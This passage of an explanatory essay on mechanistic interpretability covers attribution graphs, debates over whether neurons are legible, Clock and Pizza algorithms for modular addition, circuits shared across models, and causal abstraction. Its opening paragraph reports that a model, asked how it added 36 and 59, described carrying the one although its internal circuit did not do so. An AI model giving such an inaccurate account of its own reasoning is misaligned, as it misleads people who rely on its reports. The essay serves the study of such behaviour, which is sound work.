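The team also looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the rough size of the sum. Another works out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. If the rough estimate is between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, because that is the only number in the range that ends in 5. Unlike Marr's cash register, the model doesn't carry a digit from one column to the next. But when asked how it got the answer, it described the usual method of carrying the one.

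The features for the last digit were also active in unexpected contexts, such as when the model had to predict the year in a journal citation, which depends on adding the volume number to the year the journal began. Jonas and Kording would have wanted this sort of result for a transistor, because it identifies an operation that several tasks share, whereas a lesion study might have found "the citation feature".

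These circuits answer the argument from localisation for the prompts they cover, but their coverage is limited. The researchers said their methods gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. They found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. Each graph describes a single prompt, so showing that the model handles other sums in the same way takes further work. The substitute layers reproduce the originals imperfectly, so each graph contains a remainder that nobody can interpret. Because the team fixed where the attention heads attend, the graphs can't explain why the heads attend there. The indirect-object circuit, by contrast, covers attention heads but leaves out the MLP layers.

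### Would it help if every neuron were legible?

Attribution graphs depend on a substitute network because many researchers believed that the original neurons were too muddled to study. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was mostly mistaken. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the early examples of superposition in InceptionV1. In one, a car detector seems to spread its signal over neurons that detect dogs. He now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons, so the network wasn't storing the car there. He also thinks that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about the essay.

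The essay attributes most of InceptionV1's muddle to its design. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures were extensions of an earlier job. One neuron began by detecting "iy" and came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

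A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supplies firmer evidence from a different Qwen model. The team switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the layers they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only that description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also removed neurons and substituted activations simulated from the descriptions, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. They describe what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output, as well as the text that activates it, so their work goes beyond labels to cover some causal roles.

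*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. The researchers used these neurons to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" for two inputs with little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the writer of the fourth Gospel.

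*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Potts's criticism came before the companion paper and is weaker now. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone could describe most neurons well and still understand very little of what a model does with them.

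A model may also have too many parts for a person to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models, switching off weak activations and allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At five seconds per description, a person would need about 400 hours to read the descriptions for one token in the largest model. Méloux and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can mentally simulate a model only if it has no more than a handful of interacting parts.

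This comparison makes neurons look slightly worse than it should, because the test preserves nearly everything the model predicts, and a single behaviour may involve far fewer neurons. But it does show why describing individual neurons can't replace explaining how they are organised. Cammarata suggests studying how neurons relate to each other, rather than reading them one at a time, and using AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. According to *Media Monitor*, he considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

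If neurons were legible, researchers could use them as the parts and study the network itself, rather than a substitute whose features change with the size they choose for it. Causal roles would also be much easier to propose and test. Even then, the MLP neurons are only part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, largely agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which carries information between them. Descriptions of MLP neurons also leave the attention heads unexplained.

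An accurate label can still mislead. Cammarata mentions a neuron that responds to text about the Titanic and also seemed to have some unrelated functions. In many of those cases, it was predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool that wrote the description used only the preceding text, so the description left out what the neuron was predicting. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, warn more generally that people who simplify a model to make it understandable may mistake their own abstractions for the model's. The best safeguard is to use the description to make a prediction that could prove wrong. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and checking whether they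 are more informative than the prompt itself.

The function of every part of Jonas and Kording's chip was known from the start, since each transistor is a switch. Engineers understand the chip because they also know how the switches form logic gates, how the gates form an adder, and when a program uses the adder. A neuron description such as "responds to the Titanic and predicts 'boat'" is more informative about a model's task than "switch" is about Donkey Kong, one of the games the chip ran. Researchers with a complete list of such descriptions would therefore start from a better position, but they would still have to find out which neurons work together and what each group computes.

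## The same algorithm in different circuits

In small networks trained on modular addition, researchers have largely worked out which neurons work together, what each group computes and how the groups produce an answer. The task is to add two whole numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, called the modulus. On a clock, where p is 12, seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 8 + 7 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3. The task is so well understood that a proposed algorithm is easy to check against it. Even so, researchers reported two different algorithms in these networks, and then disagreed about whether they were really one.

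### The Clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network quickly memorised its training pairs but failed on the others until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on unseen pairs then rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By then the network had to be doing something other than looking up memorised sums.

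It turns each number into an angle. The angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores this angle as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). If k is 1, the numbers go around the circle in order. If k is 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. The network then combines the two angles using the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum:

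cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the point for a + b. There is no need to subtract p, because an angle that goes past a full turn starts again from zero. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

score of c = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score, 1.

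On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The first identity gives (−0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(−0.5) = 0, and the second gives (−0.87)(−0.87) + (−0.5)(−0.5), which is 1 apart from rounding error. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, the position of 3.

With 113 numbers on one circle, there would be little room for error, since the right answer would score 1 and the numbers on either side of it would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. All five waves peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. If the five were weighted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2.

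Nanda and colleagues supported this account with evidence about what the parts compute, how they fit together and which ones matter. The weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted function of a + b explains 93 to 98% of the variation in the activations. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

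*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a very different kind of network, an image generator, to do modular addition with pictures and found that it combines periodic features using the same trigonometric identities.

### The Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and showed that similar networks can learn another one. Using a modulus of 59, they compared a standard one-layer transformer with an altered one whose attention was fixed to give every token the same weight. The Clock has to multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. Standard attention can do this because it multiplies the information it copies by a weight that varies with the input, but fixed attention can't. The altered network still learned the task perfectly, and it too arranged the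 numbers in circles.

Fixed attention can still average the two points, which gives the midpoint between them. The standard formulas for adding two cosines or two sines show where that is:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the large brackets is a direction, and it depends only on the sum. The factor in front depends only on the difference between the two numbers, and it sets how far the midpoint is from the centre. All the pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on a single line through the centre. Here are four pairs that make 3 on a 12-hour clock:

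| Pair | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 210° and 240° | 225° | 0.97 |
| 6 and 9 | 180° and 270° | 225° | 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | 30° and 60° | 45° | 0.97 |
| 4 and 11 | 120° and 330° | 45° | 0.26 |

The directions 45° and 225° are the two ends of one line, and doubling either of them gives 90°, the position of 3. To double an angle t, the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for neurons that replace negative inputs with zero, because one neuron can pass on x when it is positive and another can pass on −x when x is negative. The final scores are roughly

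score of c ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. Zhong and colleagues called the method the Pizza because the lines for different answers divide the circle into slices.

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable for some pairs. The midpoint of any two opposite points is the centre of the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so the algorithm can't distinguish these pairs by their midpoints, even though their sums, 8 and 10, are different. When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close to it, and for those pairs all the scores are so small that slight inaccuracies can change which one is highest.

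Using several frequencies solves this problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The altered network's three main circles had frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. If two numbers differ by 26, they are almost opposite on the first circle, where their midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre, but on the other two circles the distances are 0.53 and 0.34. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and it got none right when the inputs differed by certain amounts. With three circles it got 91.4% right. The rest of its accuracy came from three further circles with doubled angles, on which nearly opposite numbers become close neighbours. The standard network needed only three circles to get every sum right, and it didn't have trouble with opposite numbers.

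Both networks give the right answer to every sum, so they compute the same function, but one multiplies and the other takes absolute values. On each of the altered network's main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. "This network runs the Clock" is therefore an algorithmic claim by the test of what could change while a description stayed true, and it is false of the altered network.

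Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partway between fixed and normal. The closer attention was to normal, the more the networks tended to learn the Clock rather than the Pizza, though some may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and the team left the algorithms in those networks for later study.

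### Remainders and the Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. Their account starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, every number from 0 to 11 has its own combination of remainders after division by 3 and by 4. This gives another way to add 8 and 7 on a clock:

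1. Divide by 3. The remainders of 8 and 7 are 2 and 1, which add up to 3, or 0 after dividing by 3 again. So the answer is 0, 3, 6 or 9.
2. Divide by 4. The remainders are 0 and 3, which add up to 3. So the answer is 3, 7 or 11.
3. The only number on both lists is 3.

Each list is a coset, a set of equally spaced numbers that share a remainder. This method can't work exactly for 59 or 113 because they are prime, but McCracken and colleagues think networks do something close to it. They define an approximate coset as a set of numbers near each other on one of the network's circles.

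On a 13-hour clock, for example, 8 + 7 = 2. At a frequency of 4, numbers that differ by 3 are next to each other on the circle, so the answer 2 has 5 and 12 as its neighbours. At a frequency of 3, numbers that differ by 4 are next to each other, so its neighbours are 6 and 11. No other number is next to 2 on both circles. The network adds up a cosine for each frequency, which gives the right answer a score of 2 and the best wrong answers, 6 and 11, a score of about 1.

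It takes surprisingly few circles to pick out one number in this way. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network uses m frequencies chosen at random for a modulus of n, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a modulus of 113, six frequencies are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer, which scores 6, leads every other answer by more than 0.6. (Nanda and colleagues' network used five.) For a modulus ten thousand times larger, 13 frequencies would give the same chance of a lead of more than 1.3.

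### A discovery or a coarser description?

The Chinese Remainder account led to new, testable predictions, even though it leaves out the difference between the Clock and the Pizza. One was that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, all the kinds of network tended to prefer frequencies that produce exact cosets. The Clock and Pizza formulas, which each describe a single circle, give no reason to expect this preference.

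McCracken and colleagues also found that in the first layer of both kinds of network, the input to a typical neuron is close to the sum of a wave that depends on a and a wave that depends on b. This weakens the original contrast. Such a sum is expected in a Pizza network but more surprising in a Clock network, where attention is supposed to have multiplied the two already.

However, the account is loose. It requires a handful of frequencies, and neurons that respond to approximate cosets, but it doesn't specify how a network gets from two inputs to a response that depends on their sum, which is the step where the Clock and the Pizza differed. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing which method it uses, since only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers. The account also assumes that neurons behave like simple waves, which is less accurate in narrow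 networks and in the later layers of transformers. McCracken and colleagues can't explain why the simplest networks they trained, with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs, use nearly every available frequency instead of a few.

In an appendix, they place their algorithm at Marr's computational level. This seems wrong, because a network that had memorised all the sums would compute the same function without any approximate cosets. Their account describes steps, so it belongs at the algorithmic level, though it is more abstract than the Clock and the Pizza. This fits Rumelhart and McClelland's suggestion that the algorithmic level has sublevels. All three descriptions can be true of the networks they were made for, and whether there is one algorithm or two seems to depend on how finely we distinguish algorithms.

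The comparison gets harder for other tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) used a wider family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition to test whether networks converge on the same solutions, and proposed a generalised version of the Clock. According to McCracken and colleagues, later work on networks that learned to combine rearrangements of a list found cosets instead. They conjecture that approximate cosets will appear across the whole family but have not tested the cases in between.

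### Changing parts during training

Language models offer a different sort of test because nobody knows the possible algorithms in advance. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test on the Pythia models, whose developers had saved copies at 154 points in training. The team looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks included identifying indirect objects and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

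Heads that copy names appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens in models of every size, at about the time the models learned the indirect-object task or just before. The models then kept this ability, although individual heads sometimes lost their function and others took it over. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the algorithm stayed the same while the heads carrying it out changed. Larger models used similar types of head but had larger circuits.

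One notable difference is that copy-suppression heads lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 small but the score of the wrong name in the Pythia models, where they therefore help with the task. The heads follow the same rule in both cases, making an already likely repeated word less likely. Whether this counts as a different algorithm depends on whether one describes the rule the heads follow or their effect on the task.

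### Algorithmic cores

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026), Joshua Schiffman suggests looking for an algorithmic core instead of matching heads. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a network's activations that is both necessary and sufficient for a task. Schiffman's method finds directions along which activations vary a lot between inputs and which strongly affect the output. It then checks whether the network still works with only those directions and fails without them.

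Schiffman first trained three small transformers to predict a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their weights had almost nothing in common. Each network had a three-dimensional core within its 64 dimensions, and the three cores were nearly at right angles to each other. Yet a change of coordinates turned one core's activity into another's almost perfectly, with correlations of about 0.99. The rule for moving from one step to the next also had nearly the same eigenvalues in all three cores as in the Markov chain. Eigenvalues describe how a system changes over time and don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so the networks carry out the same process even though their cores lie in different directions.

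In networks that learned modular addition, "add 1" was a set of rotations, consistent with the Clock algorithm, though different networks used different frequencies. Continued training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the networks add more rotations that did the same job, and their cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. A smaller number of dimensions was still enough to do the task, but stopping the network from doing it required removing many more than that. A single network can therefore contain many copies of one algorithm.

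Schiffman then studied six language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction largely controls whether a verb is singular or plural. In one example, reversing this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The positions of sentences along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 across model families.

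The indirect-object task needed two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the sentence. Reversing either made all six models prefer the wrong name. Schiffman fitted a linear rule for each model that predicts the second core from the first. Swapping the first core's activity changed the second, and a model's own rule explained 77% of that change on average, while a rule fitted to another model explained 60%.

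The borrowed rule is the most impressive of these results, because nothing about the task guaranteed that it would work. The existence of two cores is less informative, because any transformer that does the task must move information from the repeated name, where it first becomes available, to the end, where the answer has to come out. A core also shows which information a model uses more clearly than it shows how the model uses it. Reliably reversing a model's choice at the repeated name required two signals, one common to all sentences and one specific to the two names. These resemble the position and identity signals that Wang and colleagues separated in GPT-2 small, but their experiments showed more about what each signal does. Schiffman accepts that necessity, sufficiency and control are not enough to describe a mechanism.

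### Learning from examples in three models

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) describe a mechanism in more detail and separate the algorithm from its implementation. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They gave each model up to a dozen sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and had it label a new sentence. Since the labels mean nothing, the model has to infer the rule from the prompt.

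According to Gao and Gao, the models use a key-value memory, the operation that Vilas and colleagues had proposed as a building block for recalling facts:

1. Attention heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. The class becomes the key and the label is the value.
2. At the new sentence, about 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers of Qwen look for labels whose key matches the new sentence's class, and copy their values.
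3. A signal that some label has occurred more than once acts as a gate. Without it, the readers mostly attend to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful.
4. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

Two kinds of altered prompt provide the evidence for separate keys and values. When the researchers swapped the labels in Qwen's prompts, the values at the label tokens in the reader layers carried 86% of the effect on the answer. When they replaced a sentence with one from the other class but kept its label, the keys carried about 82%. Replacing a sentence with another from the same class made almost no difference.

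Gao and Gao call some links "forced", meaning that any transformer doing the task should have them, and say that others depend on training. For example, attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing to read must still attend to something. But which heads do each job, how many there are and which layers they are in can vary. They count a link as replicated if the same intervention has an effect in the same direction in another model, even if the size differs, the effect's 95% interval excludes zero, and a matched control has no effect.

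By this standard, the main links replicated, but the models differ. Qwen's readers are in layers 21 to 29 of 36, and Llama's are in layers 14 to 27 of 28. Two heads represent the new sentence's class in Qwen, while many heads do so in the other models. In Llama, removing any one head in the searched layers changed the right label's lead by at most 0.12 natural-log units, but removing 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90. Matching heads one at a time therefore could not have identified Llama's equivalent of Qwen's brakes.

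Some differences between the models seem to go beyond implementation. Llama's gate is so weak that the model still produces a label for 67% of prompts in which no label repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. In Qwen and SmolLM3, later attention heads relay part of what the readers collect, but in Llama the readers' effect on the answer doesn't depend on this relay. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels affected answers as predicted only in Qwen. Gao and Gao treat these as differences in implementation, but if passing the label from the readers to a second set of heads is a step in the algorithm, Llama's algorithm differs from that of Qwen and SmolLM3.

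The word "forced" also needs some care. A key stored at a label token can only be read there, but a transformer might do the task without storing keys at the labels. It could first find a matching sentence and then use that sentence's position to find the label, much as the indirect-object circuit uses the position of a name. Because this alternative exists, the fact that all three models store the class with the label is stronger evidence of a shared algorithm. The fact that their attention weights add up to one is not evidence of a shared algorithm, because softmax guarantees it.

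### Tests for sameness

Gao and Gao's rule for replication requires researchers to know the algorithm already. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare two models without knowing it. Their principle is that two descriptions of a process are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can examine every such network, so they use an approximation:

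1. Make variants of each model by changing components that aren't in its circuit. The variants should still run the same algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear formula can convert one network's internal activity into another's.
3. Check whether a model is more similar to its own variant than to the other model.

If it nearly always is, the score is close to 0 and the two models probably use different algorithms. If the chances are even, the score is close to 1.

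Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves. The transformers decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its contents, and each had 100 different implementations. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the measure also reflects how different two methods are. On the indirect-object task, the average scores within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were 0.73 and 0.92, while the average between the families was 0.13. This agrees with the earlier finding that Pythia's circuit differs from GPT-2's.

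The measure could wrongly treat two networks as running different algorithms for modular addition when both run the Clock but use different frequencies, because no linear formula converts a circle with a frequency of 14 into one with a frequency of 35. Relabelling the numbers first, as McCracken and colleagues do when they compare neurons, could avoid this. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that their results depend on a chosen level of abstraction. Almost every network has its own algorithm if the description is very detailed, while all networks that get the right answers share one if it gives only inputs and outputs.

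Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, suggest a more practical test, which is to check whether a circuit found with one kind of input works on another. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. The researchers used five sets of words: four from different frequency ranges, from rare to common, and one mixed. They ran an automatic circuit search three times on each set in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

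The circuits found for rare and common words differed, but the differences don't appear to reflect separate mechanisms. Depending on the model, two circuits found with words of different frequencies shared an average of 37 to 76% of their combined connections. When the researchers added the connections found for only one frequency range to those common to all ranges, performance on the other ranges improved 81 to 97% as much as on that range. In the models above 70 million parameters, the connections that most ranges shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between rare and common words also gave no sign of separate mechanisms.

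To check that their tests could detect a difference where one existed, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or using a memorised list. The tests detected the difference in six networks that demonstrably used different components for the two rules. The main result is still limited because the researchers did not look for differences between word positions or between features inside a component.

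Some of the variety among the circuits comes from the search that finds them. All the circuits for a given model come from the same network with the same weights. The search removes connections that seem dispensable, and when several routes carry the same information, small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps. The search can therefore produce several diagrams of one redundant mechanism.

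### What multiple realisation shows

Philosophers use "multiple realisation" to mean that different lower-level parts carry out the same higher-level process. Schiffman's Markov networks are a clear example because their weights and the directions they use differ, but their internal dynamics match. The 75 circuits are a weaker example because they may not be 75 different sets of working parts. The Clock and the Pizza realise one function in two ways, but whether they also realise one algorithm depends on how much detail the definition of "algorithm" includes.

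Multiple realisation does show that a list of heads isn't the whole explanation. If it were, nothing learned about Qwen's readers would apply to Llama, whose readers are different heads in different layers. Because they knew the higher-level process, Gao and Gao could predict how interventions would affect a model they had not used to develop the account, and many of these predictions were correct. This supports Levy and Bechtel's view that an abstract description can explain by picking out a pattern of organisation that many systems share.

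Finding the same algorithm in different circuits doesn't show that the higher level is independent of the parts. Someone had to look inside each network to find out that it used the algorithm, and the two modular addition networks would have seemed identical to anyone who looked only at their answers. The finding also doesn't make the higher-level description correct. Researchers still have to show that each network's states match the proposed steps, which is the purpose of formal accounts such as causal abstraction. A vague enough description will be true of many networks whatever they are doing. For example, "It moves information from earlier words to the last one" is true of every transformer that can identify an indirect object.

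Finding the same process in several models doesn't mean that the task requires it. The language models here are all transformers that learned from a great deal of similar text, which could be why they share a process. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, changing only how attention worked was enough to produce a different method. Gao and Gao's three models all have ordinary attention, so their agreement can't rule out that a model built differently would use a different method.

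## When a network counts as running an algorithm

Asking whether two networks run the same algorithm assumes that there is a fact about which algorithm each one runs. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam cast doubt on this assumption. On a common view, a physical system runs a program if its states correspond to the program's states in the right order. By this standard, a rock that is slowly warming up, and so is never in the same state twice, can run a program that alternates between two states, A and B. We can count the rock's states in the first and third minutes as A, and those in the second and fourth as B. The same method works for other objects and programs. John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

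David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that this correspondence covers only what the rock actually did. A computer running a word processor would also have responded correctly if the user had pressed a different key. So the correspondence must also hold under counterfactual changes, such as a different keypress. Chalmers found that this requirement alone doesn't exclude enough systems, so he also required the separate parts of a program's state to correspond to separate parts of the system.

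### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical theory that makes both demands precise for neural networks. The theory is meant to prevent "just-so" stories, which sound plausible but have no connection with a model's internal workings.

The first step is to write both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others, and Millière and Buckner note that any program can take this form. The algorithm is the high-level model and has only a few variables, while the network has thousands or millions. An alignment map connects the two by assigning each high-level variable its own group of neurons and specifying which activations of that group count as which values. The map can leave some neurons out.

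The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every change that the map can translate,

translation of (the network after the change) = the algorithm after the translated change

The changes that researchers usually test are interchange interventions. An interchange intervention is activation patching with a prediction attached. The experimenter runs the network on one input, called the source, and copies the activations of one group of neurons into a run on another input, called the base. The algorithm undergoes the same swap, and its output is the prediction. The score is

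interchange intervention accuracy = swaps in which the outputs match ÷ swaps tested

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think it adds the first two, stores the result in certain neurons, and then adds the third. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* tests the idea with 1, 3, 5 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source:

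1. Run the algorithm on the base. The intermediate sum is 1 + 3 = 4, and the output is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run it on the source. The intermediate sum is 4 + 5 = 9, and the output is 15.
3. Run it on the base again, but set the intermediate sum to 9. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the same swap in the network, using the neurons that supposedly store the intermediate sum, and see whether it outputs 14.

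The answer 14 is not the right sum for either input, so a network is unlikely to produce it unless those neurons do what we think. But the choice of inputs matters. The 2021 paper uses 1, 2, 3 as the base with the same source, and this pair can't show which two numbers the network adds first:

| What the swapped neurons store | Output for base 1, 2, 3 | Output for base 1, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First number + second number | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 |
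| First number + third number | 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 3 + 6 = 13 |
| Second number + third number | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 |
| All three added together | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 9 |

An algorithm can match a network's answers on every ordinary input and still fail the test. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. Its three neurons compute a − b, b − a and a + b, replacing negative results with zero, and its output is half their total. For 7 and 4, the neurons hold 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7. An algorithm that uses the first two neurons to record which number is larger, and then selects that number, fails Geiger and colleagues' own definition of a valid abstraction, although they present it as one. If we swap in the first two neurons' values from the inputs 2 and 5, which are 0 and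 3, the algorithm should select the second number, 4. The network still outputs 7, half the total of 0, 3 and 11, because it adds half the difference between the numbers to half their sum instead of selecting one of them.

Exhaustive testing is possible only for very small cases. In another of their examples, the task is to decide whether two pairs of shapes both match or both differ. Each of the four shapes is a triangle, a square or a pentagon, so there are just 81 inputs. But replacing each of the two intermediate variables with its value from a separate source input gives 81³ = 531,441 combinations. For language models, researchers have to test a sample.

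### What the test finds in trained networks

Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the test to two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences came from a logical procedure that compares them phrase by phrase. A model based on BERT got 88% of the hardest test cases right, and some of its internal states partly matched the variables in that procedure. A simpler model got 46% right and showed no such match. The map could only pick out representations that already existed in each model, so the researchers could have found no match.

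Since many features are spread over several neurons, researchers now often use distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023. For example, two neurons might store two yes-or-no values in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. Neither neuron holds either value, but rotating the axes back recovers both. The search learns a rotation for a whole layer, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. It adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, so researchers have to measure how often they match on fresh examples.

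Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this method on a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 with perfect accuracy. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, the sum of the first two numbers matched better than the other partial sums, probably because the model can combine those two before it reaches the third, though none matched perfectly. The team concluded that the model is in different states for different inputs, and they improved the match by letting the high-level algorithm vary with the input.

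One algorithm, which stores the total in a single intermediate variable and then outputs it, scored perfectly at every layer. It fits even the early layers, where the model has not yet added anything, because swapping everything that matters about the input also swaps the answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this algorithm trivial. A high score is therefore impressive only if the algorithm specifies substantive steps between the input and the answer.

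### When the map does the work

A rotation is a restricted kind of map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They proved that if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

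1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. The theorem covers swaps of values that come from real inputs, the kind of swap researchers normally test.

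This works because every input leaves a distinct trace in the activations, so the map can identify the input from them and calculate any variable in the algorithm. A swap usually creates a combination of values that no ordinary input would produce. The map can translate this combination into activations that make the network give the required answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map is therefore running the algorithm, while the network only outputs the result.

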